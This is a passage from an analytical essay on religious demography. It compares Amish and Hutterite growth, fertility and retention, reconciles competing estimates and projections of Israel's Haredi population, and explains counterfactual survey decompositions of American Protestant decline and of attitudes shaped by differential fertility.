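| 2017–2026 | 318,390 | 421,200 | 3.2% | 22 years |

Until recently, the Amish population doubled about every 20 years. That rate also fits the twentieth century, if the journalist Gardey Holmes's figure of 5,000 Amish in 1900, from *Amish Population Surpasses 400,000*, is about right. Growth over the nine years to 2026 implies a doubling time of 22 years, and growth over the last two years implies 28.

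The latest figure deserves little trust by itself. At the 2017–2024 pace, the Amish would have added about 13,800 people in the year to June 2026. The apparent slowdown is a shortfall of about 3,500 people, less than 1% of the population, and the estimates are probably not that accurate. Amish America's *The Amish Now Live In Mexico* (2026) points out that about three of the 43 settlements listed as new in 2026 seem to date from earlier years, and that the compilers have previously had to correct for the unusually large districts of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania.

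The district counts even suggest that growth sped up. The number of districts rose by 76 in the year to June 2025 and by 171 the next year, yet the estimated population rose by about 10,000 in both years. The average fell from 132 people per district in 2025 to 128 in 2026, so the compilers must have concluded that districts had become smaller. In Holmes County, Ohio, the second-largest settlement, they recorded ten more districts and 265 fewer people. That could be correct, since families leave and crowded districts divide, but a small change in assumed district size could produce or hide the whole slowdown in the population estimates.

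Two slow years in a row are somewhat better evidence, because an undercount would now have to be about 1.7% to explain them. The doubling time calculated over nine years is much more reliable, since a 1% error in the 2026 total would still leave it between about 21.5 and 23 years.

Fertility and retention provide a separate check on the doubling time. In an interview with Penn State, the demographer Cory Anderson estimated an average of 6.1 children per woman and retention of about 85%. With mothers aged 31 on average when they give birth, the population would double every 24 years at those rates. Steven Nolt, who directs the Young Center, gives higher figures in WYSU's *Your new neighbors may drive a buggy*, with six to seven children per family and nearly 90% staying. At 6.5 children and 90% retention, the population would double every 21 years. At 6.1 children, nearly every child would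 have to stay for it to double in 20 years. About 22 years therefore seems a better working figure than 20 or 28.

The choice matters more the further ahead one looks. About 415,000 Amish live in the United States, which has roughly 340 million people. If the national population stayed the same, the Amish would need three doublings to reach 1% of it and a little over six to reach 10%. The dates below are rounded to the nearest five years.

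| Doubling time | 1% of the US population | 10% of the US population |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 2085 | 2155 |
| 22 years | 2095 | 2170 |
| 28 years | 2110 | 2205 |

If the national population grew by 0.5% a year, the dates in the middle row would be later, at about 2105 and 2195. If it shrank by 0.5% a year, they would be earlier, at about 2085 and 2150. The dates for 10% assume that Amish family size and retention will not fall for another four to six generations, but there is already some evidence that family size is falling.

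### Family size and birth control

Average Amish fertility has not changed much in fifty years. Stone and colleagues note that earlier research with historical census data also found about six children per woman, and they found no consistent trend in their own survey series between 2000 and 2021. Fertility fell after 2005–2009 among all Pennsylvania Dutch speakers but rose among Germanic-language speakers without phones. Anderson's figure of 6.1 is older than it looks, since Amish America reports that his study mainly covers 2002 to 2011.

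The differences within a settlement are clearer. Shetler and Anderson (2025), in *Neighbors’ social attitudes predict variations in live births among the Amish*, analysed 5,706 married couples in Holmes County. After allowing for the wife's decade of birth and where the couple lived, couples in strict denominations had 30% more births than couples in lenient ones, and farming couples had 20% more than others. Among lenient couples who had finished having children, wives born in the 1960s had about 16% fewer births than wives born before 1940. Strict couples showed no clear decline, though that comparison included only 335 of them. Lenient couples make up 85% of the sample, so births have fallen for most of the settlement, though only from about six children per couple to five.

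Older lenient couples living near a village also had fewer children. Households next door to a village had an estimated one child fewer, roughly, than those 15 kilometres away. Contact with shops and less observant neighbours may change how many children couples want, or couples who want smaller families may choose to live near villages. The study recorded where people lived in 2014, often long after their children were born, so it can't separate these explanations.

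Amish teaching forbids contraception. To see whether couples limit births anyway, Stone and colleagues looked at how quickly births to married women fall with age. Without deliberate limits, births decline slowly through the thirties as women become less fertile. If couples stop once they have enough children, births decline much more steeply. Demographers summarise the difference in an index, Coale–Trussell's *m*, which is near 0 when couples don't limit births and usually between 1 and 4 when they do.

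American women in general showed strong evidence of birth control, while Amish women showed only a little. Pennsylvania Dutch speakers aged 35 to 39 showed hints of it, and the directories suggested that some women over 44 had deliberately stopped having children. The families with farms and no phones showed no evidence of it. At their rates, a woman married throughout her childbearing years would have about 11 children, compared with 8.4 for all Pennsylvania Dutch speakers and 4.1 for American women generally. So some Amish have probably begun to use birth control, on a small scale and mostly in the less strict churches.

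### Which Amish children stay

The 85% figure combines affiliations with very different retention rates. Charles Hurst and David McConnell of the College of Wooster studied the Amish of Ohio, and *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish* gives their figures for 2005. The Andy Weaver Amish, a strict group that split off in 1955, kept 97% of their children. The Old Order, the mainstream affiliation, kept 86%. The New Order, a more lenient group dating from the 1960s, kept 60%. The average was 83%. MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups* reports an even wider range, with fewer than 6% leaving the more traditional groups and about half leaving the most progressive.

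Even the New Order's 60% retention is far above the 32% needed to break even in the earlier example with five children per woman. The sociologist Donald Kraybill, whom MAP Ministry cites, says that progressive Amish already live much like members of related churches that permit cars, so leaving requires little change. People who leave for those churches no longer count as Amish, but they may keep most of their religion and perhaps some of the preference for large families.

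Strict Amish groups have more children than lenient ones and retain more of them, so their share of the Amish should grow. If births differ between the groups as they do in Holmes County, and strict groups retain 97% of their children while lenient groups retain 86%, the strict share of couples would rise from 15% to about 21% in one generation and 28% in two. This shift would support average fertility and retention even if both fell slightly within the lenient churches.

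Retention also rose during the twentieth century, even though the outside world offered young people far more in 2000 than in 1930. Gardey Holmes cites a case study, described by Nolt, in which retention rose from the upper 70s in the 1930s to 90% in 2000. Anderson, too, thinks fewer people have left in recent years.

### Does leaving select for staying?

In *Assortative Mating, Class, and Caste*, the anthropologist Henry Harpending and the physicist Gregory Cochran proposed a genetic explanation for the rise in Amish retention. The Amish descend almost entirely from about 200 founders in the eighteenth century and marry within the faith. Anderson's team found only 154 converts over 70 or 80 years. Some people leave in every generation, presumably those least suited to Amish life. If temperament is partly inherited, the children of those who stay will on average be slightly better suited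 to that life than their parents' generation was, and fewer of them will leave. Harpending and Cochran suggest that this favours traits such as perseverance, respect for authority and a liking for work. Rowthorn's model of a religious predisposition produces rising retention in much the same way.

To estimate roughly how much selection could explain, suppose the inclination to leave follows a bell curve, the 22% most inclined leave in the first generation, and 30% of the variation is genetic. About 19% of the next generation would leave, and 16% of the one after that. If half the variation were genetic, 17% and then 13% would leave. In the case study, retention rose from the upper 70s to 90% in a little over two generations. Selection alone could account for that only if about 80% of the variation were genetic, which is high for any behavioural trait. Selection might still be responsible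 for a good part of the rise.

Selective leaving works too slowly to explain the differences between affiliations well. In 2005 the Andy Weaver and New Order groups had existed for no more than fifty years, less than two generations, yet the Andy Weaver group lost 3% of its children and the New Order lost 40%. Selective leaving should also have worked fastest in the New Order, which lost the most people. Either the groups' rules and surroundings explain the gap, or the original splits sorted families by how committed they already were.

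The social explanations fit this pattern better. Kraybill says that conservative Amish tend to live in more secluded places, and that their restrictions make the outside world seem distant and intimidating. The same reasoning could explain the rise over time, because some people who grew up Amish may have found the outside world less attractive than their grandparents did. A young person who left in 1930 moved into a rural society that still resembled the one at home. By 2000, someone who left had an eighth-grade education and had to compete for work with people who had grown up with cars, television and college. Amish parents had also moved many of their children from public schools to their own, where their classmates were Amish too.

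Retention that came from selection would last even if the Amish had much closer contact with other Americans, while retention that depends on schools, seclusion and distance could fall within a generation if those changed. The evidence seems to favour the social causes. Selection is a plausible additional cause, but nobody has measured it directly.

### Farmland and the move to other work

Farming used to sustain these conditions. Ericksen, Ericksen and Hostetler (1980) argued that because farming was so important to Amish values, people who couldn't get a farm might find it hard to remain Amish. This worry was reasonable in Lancaster County, where completed families averaged slightly more than seven children and each new household would ideally have had its own land.

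Many Amish have since stopped farming. Nolt dates the shift to the 1980s, when population growth and rising prices made land hard to obtain and small farms became less profitable. Many families turned to small businesses such as metalworking and furniture-making. By 2014, about 85% of household heads in the Holmes County sample had non-farming occupations, and Gardey Holmes puts the national figure for men at about two-thirds.

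So far this doesn't seem to have driven many people out. Retention was high or rising over the same decades, and Amish America's *Who are the Andy Weaver Amish?* notes that even the Andy Weaver group, with its 97% retention, has moved out of farming. Farm families may still keep more of their children than other families in the same church, as Ericksen and colleagues' argument implies, but a farm evidently isn't necessary for high retention. A workshop beside the house also lets children work with their parents and spend most of the day with other Amish people, unlike a job in an outside factory.

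Further loss of farms should also have a limited effect on births. If farming itself causes the 20% difference in Holmes County, losing every remaining farm there would lower average births by only about 3%, because so few families still farm. The effect might be smaller still, since the families that keep farming were probably more traditional to begin with. The larger risk is that a generation raised around customers, phones and wages will want different things, and the women in that generation have not finished having children.

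Land still limits where the Amish can live. Nolt says every family needs at least a small horse pasture, and most want a large garden, so they spread out. There were 728 settlements in 2026, and slightly more than half had only one district. *How Do I Count Thee?* (Donnermeyer 2021) found that most measures of Amish society, including settlements, households and ordained men, had doubling times within a few years of 20 years. The supply of places to settle had therefore roughly kept pace with the population, at least until then.

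### The Hutterites

The Hutterites are also Anabaptists, but they own property in common and live in farming colonies, mostly on the plains of western Canada and the northern United States. They arrived in North America in the late nineteenth century and became famous among demographers for the size of their families. *Modelling the age pattern of fertility* puts the average at around 10 children per married woman for generations born up to the early 1900s. Colony preachers checked the family records for consistency, so this figure is unusually reliable. Joseph Eaton and Albert Mayer's classic 1953 study traced the population's growth from 443 people in 1880 to 8,542 in 1950. It doubled about every 16 years, faster than the Amish grew at any time in the past century.

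By the late twentieth century, estimates of Hutterite family size had fallen to nearer five children than ten. These later figures are rougher, because most of the research covers particular colonies or one branch, but there is little doubt that fertility fell steeply. It fell even though the Hutterites had kept their German dialect, their colony schools and their opposition in principle to birth control.

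Researchers have proposed both economic and medical causes. A colony that outgrows its land divides in two and has to buy and equip a second large farm, so colonies had reason to delay dividing as land became more expensive. Machinery also reduced the number of workers a colony needed, so young men waited longer for responsible jobs and couples married later. Women were also seeing doctors who could offer contraception or sterilisation, sometimes on health grounds that a colony found easier to accept.

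Later marriage can explain only part of a fall from ten children per woman to five. A woman who had ten children gave birth about once every two years, so marrying four years later would have meant about two fewer children. The rest of the fall must come from fewer births within marriage, which requires couples to limit births in some way, whatever the official teaching.

The Hutterite decline shows that isolation does not guarantee a high birth rate. Separate schools and a separate language don't make land cheaper or create work for a colony's young men. The Amish have responded to the same land shortage by changing occupations and moving to new counties, and their birth rate has fallen much less so far. If Amish families also halved, from about six children to three, and 85% of children still stayed in the church, the Amish population would eventually take a century to double instead of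 24 years. At that rate, it would take about three hundred years to reach 1% of the national population, assuming the national population stayed constant.

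## Registers, surveys and projections of Israel's Haredim

The Israeli government collects much more information about its citizens' religious lives than the American government does. It records which schools children attend, and its surveys ask adults how religious they are. But it has no list of who is Haredi, and two institutes that published detailed reports at the end of 2025 gave estimates of the community's size that differ by about 140,000 people.

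### Two estimates of the present population

The Israel Democracy Institute, a research organisation in Jerusalem, puts the number of Haredim in Israel at 1,452,350, or 14.3% of the population, in its *Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox Society in Israel 2025* (Cahaner and Malach, 2025). *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025* (Regev and Miletzky, 2025) gives a lower figure of 1.31 million, or 12.9%. Regev and Miletzky work with the Institute for Strategy and Haredi Policy. Eli Paley, the founder of a Haredi policy organisation, set up that institute.

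Cahaner and Malach's figure of 1,452,350 Haredim in 2025 is a projection rather than a count. Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics estimated the Haredi population at 948,000 in 2015, using a survey in which people describe their own religiosity, and projected it forward from there. In earlier yearbooks the institute identified Haredim with its own algorithm, but for this edition it switched to the bureau's figures.

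Regev and Miletzky start from government records, including the population registry, tax files and school enrolments. They mapped thousands of schools that operated in the past decade under Haredi or state-religious supervision. An algorithm then classifies people as Haredi or not, based on their links to those schools and other predictors such as where they live. Records and surveys can classify the same family differently. A mother who calls herself "very religious" in a survey but sends her children to a Haredi school would probably count as Haredi in the records and not in the survey.

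The institutes disagree less than it appears from their headline figures. *Haredim in Israel 2050* (Malach, Yakir and Kenneth Portal 2026), published a month after the yearbook, gives the Israel Democracy Institute's own projection, based on government records. It puts Haredim at 11.5% of the population in 2020 and 14.5% in 2030. The midpoint of the two is 13.0%, almost the same as Regev and Miletzky's 12.9%. Malach and his colleagues consider this projection more accurate than the bureau's, and they write that early results from the bureau's update look similar to it. They still use the bureau's old projection in most of their study, because it is official and the difference hardly affects their economic results.

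Other figures don't clearly favour either number. Cahaner and Malach's table of Haredim by town, taken from the bureau, adds up to 1.34 million for 2023, almost exactly what the 2015 projection implies for that year. The projection may have held up well, or the bureau may have scaled the town figures to match it. Haredi schools taught 21% of Israel's pupils in 2024–25. The 2015 projection puts Haredim at 22% of people under 20, while Regev and Miletzky's figures put them at about 20%. Ynet's *Israel's population grows to 10.1 million on Rosh Hashanah eve* (2025) reports bureau figures in which 11.4% of Jews identify as ultra-Orthodox. If that refers to adults, it also falls between the two estimates, which imply about 12% and 11%. A share close to 13% seems most likely, but these checks can't exclude 14%.

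*Israeli Demographics* (2021), an article in the journal *Strategic Assessment*, argues that choosing which population figures to present is itself a statement. Both institutes have a stake in the figures. The Israel Democracy Institute describes itself as independent and non-partisan. The Azrieli, Gilbert and Glazer foundations, along with some anonymous ones, fund its yearbook. Malach and his colleagues want the state to make its support for Haredim conditional on core school subjects, army service and work, and a larger Haredi population makes that seem more urgent. Paley, who is also president of the Paley Foundation, complains in his foreword to the other report that people use data to portray Haredim as a threat to Israel's future, and a smaller figure makes that portrayal less convincing. The Wohl Foundation paid for his institute's data centre.

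The smaller number is therefore fairly well supported, because it comes from the Israel Democracy Institute's own records. Researchers have also moved between the two organisations. Eitan Regev co-wrote the Israel Democracy Institute's main study of people who leave the community. According to that institute's page on its *Ultra-Orthodox in Israel Program*, the programme's head, Ronny Barboy, used to be a senior researcher at the Haredi institute.

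### Fertility and its decline

Haredi fertility peaked in the early 2000s. Regev and Miletzky find that it fell from 7.3 children per woman in 2003 to 6.2 in 2020, the lowest in more than forty years, and was still 6.2 in 2023. The bureau's figures, which go by women's own description of their religiosity, show a smaller drop, from 7.2 in 2003–2005 to 6.5 in 2021–2023. (Cahaner and Malach's English summary, *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025*, gives 7.5 as the starting point, but the table in their Hebrew edition has 7.2.)

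The two series also differ in how quickly fertility fell. In the bureau's series, it had fallen to 6.5 by 2007–2009 and has stayed between 6.5 and 6.8 since. In Regev and Miletzky's series, it fell more gradually and levelled off only around 2020.

Even the lower figure is far above the 2.3 children per woman that Regev and Miletzky report for other Jews. With 6.2 children against 2.3, break-even retention is 37%, so Haredim would gain on other Jews even if more than half of their children left. Break-even retention is 42% against Israel's Arabs, who have 2.6 children per woman.

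The average doesn't show the large differences between the three main streams. The table combines Regev and Miletzky's fertility rates with defection rates for adults aged 20 to 64 in 2017. The defection rates come from the Israel Democracy Institute's *Transitions Between Religious Groups among Israeli Jews*, by Regev and Gabriel Gordon (2021). Litvak is another name for the Lithuanian stream. Chabad, a Hasidic movement that Regev and Miletzky count separately, makes up the remaining 4%.

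| Stream | Share of Haredim | Highest fertility in 2000–2003 | Fertility in 2023 | Left the community | Net growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasidic | 29% | 7.8 | 7.0 | 5.4% | 3.3 |
| Litvak | 34% | 7.4 | 6.6 | 8.6% | 3.0 |
| Sephardic | 32% | 6.9 | 5.3 | 26.4% | 2.0 |

Sephardic fertility has fallen by 1.6 children since the early 2000s, twice as much as in either other stream. Sephardic women therefore account for about half the overall decline, although their stream is only a third of the community. Sephardic Haredim also lose the most children to defection. If these rates lasted for a generation and nobody joined, the Sephardic share of the three streams would fall from about 34% to 24%. This shift alone would raise average Haredi fertility by about 0.15 children, much as the growth of strict churches supports the Amish average. Joiners would weaken the effect, because most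 are Sephardic.

Today's large Haredi families are partly the result of a rise in fertility after 1955, when Haredi women had 4.8 children on average. Sephardic women already had about 7 then, while Litvak women had 3.7. Regev and Miletzky link the rise to the "society of learners", in which married men study religious texts full time and large families gained religious and social prestige. They suggest that fertility has fallen since 2003 because of cuts in child allowances, expensive housing, women's entry into more demanding jobs, and more attention to women's physical and mental health.

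The best explanation depends on which series is right. If fertility dropped within a few years and then stopped falling, as in the bureau's figures, the cuts in allowances are the most natural cause. Women's work explains that pattern poorly, because the share of women with jobs kept rising long after the drop, from just over half in 2002 to 81% now. A gradual decline until 2020 would fit women's work and housing costs better. Neither series comes with a test that distinguishes between these causes.

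Some of the decline could also be due to women postponing births. Regev and Miletzky report that the share of Haredim aged 18 to 24 who are married fell from 46% in 2014 to about 35% in 2024, a sign of later marriage. In the bureau's data, annual births per 1,000 women fell from 329 to 304 at ages 20–24 and from 384 to 330 at ages 25–29 between 2003–2005 and 2021–2023. These two drops together account for about 0.4 of the 0.7-child decline. But Haredi women had their first child at an average age of 23.3 in both 2003 and 2023, so postponement probably explains only a small part of the decline so far.

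High fertility can also fall much further than this, as it did among Arab women in Israel, who had more children than Haredi women for most of the 1970s, with a peak of 6.2 per woman. Haredi schools and early marriage make a fall that large less likely among Haredim, but their current rate has lasted no longer than the Arab rate had then.

### How many people leave

Researchers in Israel measure defection by comparing how people grew up with how they describe themselves now. Out for Change, an organisation that helps people who leave the Haredi community, did this with the bureau's Social Survey, which in some years asked adults how religious their home was when they were 15. Tercatin's *Study finds growing numbers leaving Haredi community, but many staying religious* reports the organisation's results by year of birth.

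| Year of birth | Grew up Haredi and no longer identify as Haredi |
|---|---|
| 1957–1961 | about 13% |
| 1962–1981 | about 7.5% |
| 1982–1986 | 8.9% |
| 1987–1991 | 10.3% |
| 1992–1996 | 11.3% |
| 1997–2001 | 12.5% |

Defection was higher still among people born before 1957. Adar Anisman, the organisation's head of research, explains that the community was more open in Israel's early decades and closed itself off from the 1970s, which made leaving harder. The recent rise is a return towards that earlier level. The last group's defection rate may still increase, because most people who leave do so by 25 and the group's youngest members were about 22 when the bureau collected the data. Amish retention, by contrast, has risen.

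Regev and Gordon found that 13.3% of adults aged 20 to 64 who had grown up Haredi had left by 2017. That is higher than Out for Change's figure for almost every cohort in that age range, probably because Regev and Gordon defined a Haredi upbringing more broadly. They note that some of the people they counted as leavers had attended Haredi schools but may never have called themselves Haredi.

The lowest estimates of defection come from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. In its *Israel's Religiously Divided Society* (2016), 8% of Israeli Jews said they grew up Haredi, and fewer than 1% of all Israeli Jews had grown up Haredi and left. So at least 87% of those raised Haredi, and probably over 90%, had stayed. By comparison, only 54% of those raised modern Orthodox still identified that way, according to Maltz's *First Pew Study in Israel Finds Increasing Polarization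 Amongst Jews*. Pew repeated the questions in 2024, and again fewer than 1% of Israeli Jews had left the Haredim. But that survey interviewed only 591 Jews, and Pew's *4 facts about religious switching within Judaism in Israel* gives no Haredi retention rate because too few of them had grown up Haredi.

These results are compatible. Pew averages over adults of all ages, including the middle-aged cohorts who rarely left. Because the group is so small and Pew reports whole-number percentages, defection rates of 6% and 9% would both appear as "fewer than 1%" of Israeli Jews. For a forecast, the rate among young adults matters most, and it is 12% to 14% in the larger studies.

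The average rate of leaving also overstates defection from established families. Regev and Gordon found that at least 28% of leavers aged 19 to 25 were the children of parents who had joined the community. Such families add to the count of joiners in one generation and of leavers in the next, but end up roughly where they began. Even so, established Sephardic families lose about 20%.

People joining the Haredim used to make up for those leaving. Among adults aged 20 to 64 in 2017, Regev and Gordon counted about 59,500 who had joined and 53,400 who had left. Both trends favoured the community most among people born in the 1970s, who were in their twenties when subsidies were generous. Among those born from 1993 to 1997, leavers outnumbered joiners by about 7,300.

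### What leavers keep, and what leaving costs

Most former Haredim remain religious. In Out for Change's analysis, 46% call themselves religious, 20% traditional-religious, 16% traditional but not very religious, and 18% secular. Regev and Gordon likewise found that 64% were religious or very religious. Some who call themselves "very religious" still send their children to Haredi schools, so a researcher using school records might not count them as having left.

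This matters for the two-type model, in which people who leave a group have as many children as is usual outside it. Cahaner and Malach give fertility rates of 3.7 for religious Jewish women, 2.8 for the traditional-religious, 2.2 for the less observant traditional group and 2.0 for secular women. If former Haredim have as many children as the people whose label they adopt, they average about 3.0, which is less than half the Haredi rate but above the average for other Jews. Defection would then slow Haredi growth, make the rest of Jewish society somewhat more religious and slightly raise its birth rate.

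Leaving is hard, especially for men. Myers-JDC-Brookdale Institute's *Migration Without a Passport*, based on interviews with former Haredim and the professionals who work with them, found that men from Haredi schools typically lack the English and mathematics that colleges and employers require. Out for Change found that 58% of former Haredi men with jobs did low-skilled work, compared with 33% of current Haredi men. *Migration Without a Passport* reports that most leavers go through temporary or long-term estrangement from their families, but only 10% of those in Out for Change's own survey were completely cut off from their parents. Both findings could be right if estrangement often ends after some years.

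Some of these barriers are getting lower. Regular internet use among Haredim rose from 28% in 2008–09 to 69% in 2024, according to Cahaner and Malach. The share of Haredi primary pupils in state-run Haredi schools, which many parents choose because they want to improve their children's job prospects, rose from 0.6% in 2014 to 7.8% in 2026. Better schooling would make it easier both to leave and to earn a living while staying. Defection was already rising among people born in the 1980s, before most Haredim were online, so the internet can't fully explain it.

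### Two brakes on growth

Falling fertility and net defection both slow Haredi growth, and Regev and Miletzky's figures let us separate the two effects. Births minus deaths now add 3.85% to the Haredi population each year, and net defection (leavers minus joiners) reduces that growth to 3.45%. At these rates, net defection lengthens the doubling time from about 18 years to 20 and leaves the community about 14% smaller after forty years than it would otherwise be.

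This is a small effect for a community that loses 13.5% of its young people, the rate Regev and Miletzky assume. Each generation has this loss only once, so it is spread over nearly thirty years and comes to about half a percentage point a year. Joiners also offset part of it. Regev and Miletzky assume that 1.5% of young non-Haredi Jews become Haredi. Because young non-Haredi Jews outnumber young Haredim by about three and a half to one, these joiners replace roughly two in every five leavers.

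When people leave the Haredi population, it also loses their descendants, so the eventual loss is larger than the number who leave. Regev and Gordon expected 420,000 people to leave between 2017 and 2067 and 176,000 to join, a net loss of 244,000. But their projected Haredi population for 2067 was 925,000 lower than the bureau's, 5.86 million instead of 6.78 million. The rest of the Jewish population was only 600,000 higher than in the bureau's projection, presumably because leavers have smaller families. Accounting for these moves reduced the projected Haredi share of Jews in 2067 from 41% to 36%.

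A further fall in fertility could slow growth more than defection does now. Regev and Miletzky calculate that if Haredi women averaged 5 children instead of 6.2 over the next forty years, there would be 3.8 million Haredim in 2065 instead of 5.1 million, about a quarter fewer. On their figures, a fall of roughly 0.6 children per woman would slow growth as much as all present net defection does. Defection could also grow, and if the net loss doubled, the population would take 23 years to double instead of 20.

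### Projections to 2050 and 2065

For years, official planning has used the bureau's projection that Haredim will be 32% of Israel's population by 2065. Regev and Miletzky's scenarios put that share between 18% and 23%. For 2050, the bureau projects 24.4%, and the Israel Democracy Institute's records-based projection is 22%. The figures with asterisks below are estimates made by simple interpolation or by continuing each projection's growth.

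| Projection | 2025 | 2050 | 2065 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Bureau of Statistics, from 2015 data | 14.3% | 24.4% | 32% |
| Israel Democracy Institute, from government records | 13%* | 22% | 29%* |
| Regev and Miletzky, 6.2 children per woman | 12.9% | 18%* | 23% |
| Regev and Miletzky, 5 children per woman | 12.9% | 16%* | 18% |

(The text of Regev and Miletzky's report gives the 2065 population in their highest scenario as 1.5 million. This must be a slip. Their chart has 5.13 million, and 1.31 million people growing at 3.45% a year would number about 5.1 million after forty years.)

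The two institutes' projections start at almost the same point in 2025 but differ by about four percentage points by 2050, so the present size of the community can't explain the gap. Much of it comes from different assumptions about how fast the rest of the population will grow. Regev and Miletzky assume that the non-Haredi Jewish population will keep growing at 1.49% a year and the Arab population at 2.34%, while the bureau's projection implies average growth of only about 0.9% and 1.5%.

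If there are 5.13 million Haredim in 2065, as in Regev and Miletzky's highest scenario, but the other groups are as large as the bureau expects, the Haredi share is 27.5%. So about half of the difference between the bureau's 32% and Regev and Miletzky's 23% comes from their projecting fewer Haredim, and the other half from their projecting more of everyone else. With the bureau's numbers for the other groups, their whole range rises from 18–23% to 22–28%.

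Malach and colleagues object to this assumption, arguing that growth among non-Haredi Jews has clearly been slowing for a decade. Regev and Miletzky reply, in effect, that they see no slowdown over three decades and even a slight acceleration over the last two. Recent population figures support the objection. Regev and Miletzky's combined rates for the three groups imply national growth of 1.9% a year, but JNS's *Israel's population hits 10,178,000* reports growth of 1.1% in both 2024 and 2025. Weinreb (2025), a demographer at the Taub Center, a social policy institute in Jerusalem, attributes the slowdown mainly to migration, which could reverse. These two years also fell during and just after a war, so they are a poor basis for a forty-year forecast.

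A more lasting problem with holding every group's current growth rate fixed is that it overstates the future size of other Jews and Arabs much more than that of the Haredim. With thirty years to a generation, a population with 2.3 children per woman grows by about 0.3% a year in the long run, and one with 2.6 children by about 0.7%. Other Jews and Arabs have recently grown faster than that because of immigration and because their populations are fairly young, an effect that fades as they age. The Haredi rate of 6.2 children per woman can sustain growth of about 3.7% a year before defection.

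The bureau's 32% is probably too high as well, because it starts from a larger Haredi population and seems to leave out defection. A share of between 22% and 29% in 2065 is easier to defend than either 18% or 32%. The lower end requires fertility to fall to about five children soon and stay there, and forecasters have expected a similar fall before. JNS's *The future of Israel's haredi population* quotes an older forecast, published by the Israel Democracy Institute, that Haredi fertility would fall to 5.5 by 2025–2029. In 2023 it was still 6.2 or 6.5.

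The same forecast put Haredim at 14% of the population in 2024. According to Ynet's *One in eight Israelis is Haredi; decline in birth rates continues*, the Haredi institute's records put the share at 12.5% at the end of that year. If the records are right, the forecasters overestimated the Haredi share even though they expected fertility to fall more than it did. They probably started with too large a population or underestimated how many people would leave the Haredi community.

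None of these projections makes Haredim a majority by 2065. Even in the bureau's projection, they would be 48% of people under 20, 28% of those aged 20 to 64 and 11% of those over 65. If the Israel Democracy Institute's records-based projection continued at its pace for the 2040s, Haredim would reach half of the population around 2100. That would require their advantage in births and their retention to last another two generations after 2050, which is longer than the present combination of very high fertility and low defection has existed.

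## Survey studies that separate births from changes of religion

The Amish and the Haredim keep so many of their children that births drive most of the change in their numbers. In larger religions many more people join and leave, so a group can gain share because its members have more children, outsiders join, or other groups lose members. Researchers separate these causes with a counterfactual calculation. They recompute the change as if all groups had had equally large families, or as if nobody had changed religion, and attribute the difference between the actual and recomputed change to the factor they removed.

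Suppose 400 adults belong to group A and 600 to group B. Adults in A have 1.5 children each and adults in B have one, so each group raises 600 children. A fifth of A's children join B when they grow up, and a twentieth of B's join A.

| Calculation | A's share of the next generation | Change from 40% |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | 42.5% | +2.5 points |
| Nobody switches | 50% | +10 points |
| Both groups have equal families | 35% | −5 points |

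Births alone would have added ten points and switching alone would have removed five. The actual gain was 2.5 points rather than five because larger families also meant that A had more children who could leave. A researcher who starts with no switching and adds the fertility gap will credit births with 10 points, while one who starts with the actual result and removes the gap will credit them with 7.5. Both methods are legitimate, so the percentage of a change that births "explain" depends partly on the order of the calculation.

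### Mainline and conservative Protestants

The classic study of this kind concerns American Protestants. In 1973, 57% of those aged 25 to 74 belonged to mainline denominations, such as the Methodists, Lutherans, Presbyterians and Episcopalians. By 1998 only 47% did, and the rest belonged to conservative denominations such as the Southern Baptists and the Assemblies of God. Christianity Today's *Tell Me Again* (2004) says Dean Kelley framed the debate about this shift for three decades. He argued that conservative churches were growing because their strict demands attracted new members. Many later writers assumed that people were leaving mainline churches for conservative ones in growing numbers.

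Hout, Greeley and Wilde (2001), in *The Demographic Imperative in Religious Change in the United States*, tested this with the General Social Survey, a survey of American adults that since 1974 has recorded both the denomination people grew up in and the one they belong to now. Across the cohorts born from 1903 to 1973, the mainline share of Protestants fell by 22 percentage points. Their model projects each cohort forward by a generation. It multiplies the size of each type of denomination by its natural increase, then adds the people who joined and subtracts those who left. They ran it with all the observed data, and again with only some of the causes varying.

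| What varies in the model | Predicted fall in mainline share | Percentage of the actual fall |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 23 points | 105% |
| Births only | 17 points | 76% |
| Switching from mainline to conservative only | 1 point | 4% |
| Switching from conservative to mainline only | 8 points | 36% |
| All switching, with equal births | 10 points | 43% |

The usual explanation fit the data poorly because the rate of switching from mainline to conservative churches had stayed near 13%. But among people raised in conservative denominations, the share who became mainline fell from 21% to 9%. Joining a mainline church had once been a common step for people with more education than their parents, but it became much less common.

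The births result reflects a fertility gap that was large early in the twentieth century but had mostly closed before anyone calculated its effect. Conservative Protestant women born in the first years of the century averaged over one child more than mainline women. The gap was half a child for women born around 1920 and 0.15 of a child for those born in 1951. The larger gap in earlier years will keep shifting the Protestant population until the cohorts it shaped have died.

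The 76% figure is approximate. If we remove births from the full model instead of adding them to an empty one, they account for a little under 60% of the fall. Leaving out respondents under 35, some of whom may return to the church they grew up in, raises the births-only figure to 93%. Hout and colleagues also had no fertility figures by denomination for women born before 1900, so they assumed that the fertility gap had grown in a straight line from zero in 1850. It seems safe to say that births explain more than half of the fall.

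Their description of the explanation as "demographic, not ideological" is harder to accept, because they also point out that mainline clergy campaigned for family planning while conservative Protestants opposed it. If that teaching affected how many children people had, strictness did help conservative churches grow, through births rather than converts.

Conservatives' higher fertility greatly increased their share of Protestants but barely changed their share of all American adults, because Protestants fell from 63% of adults in the early 1970s to 54% in the late 1990s. Multiplying the conservative share of Protestants by the Protestant share of adults gives a rise in conservative Protestants from about 27% of adults to about 29%. *Explaining the Rise of Americans with No Religious Preference* reports that the proportion of adults with no religion doubled during the 1990s, from 7% to 14%.

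### Attitudes to abortion and same-sex marriage

The same kind of calculation works for opinions. Large families supply more of the next generation, so opinions common in them spread if children take after their parents. Vogl and Freese (2020), in *Differential fertility makes society more conservative on family values*, measured this using 12,017 adults' answers to the General Social Survey between 2004 and 2018. They weighted each person by one divided by the number of children in the family that person grew up in, so someone from a family with six children counts as a sixth of a person and each family counts once.

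In the actual survey, 57% of adults opposed abortion on request and 41% opposed same-sex marriage. With the weights applied, the figures were 53% and 38%. Differential fertility in the previous generation had therefore added 3.6 points to opposition to abortion and 3.0 points to opposition to same-sex marriage, calculated from the unrounded figures.

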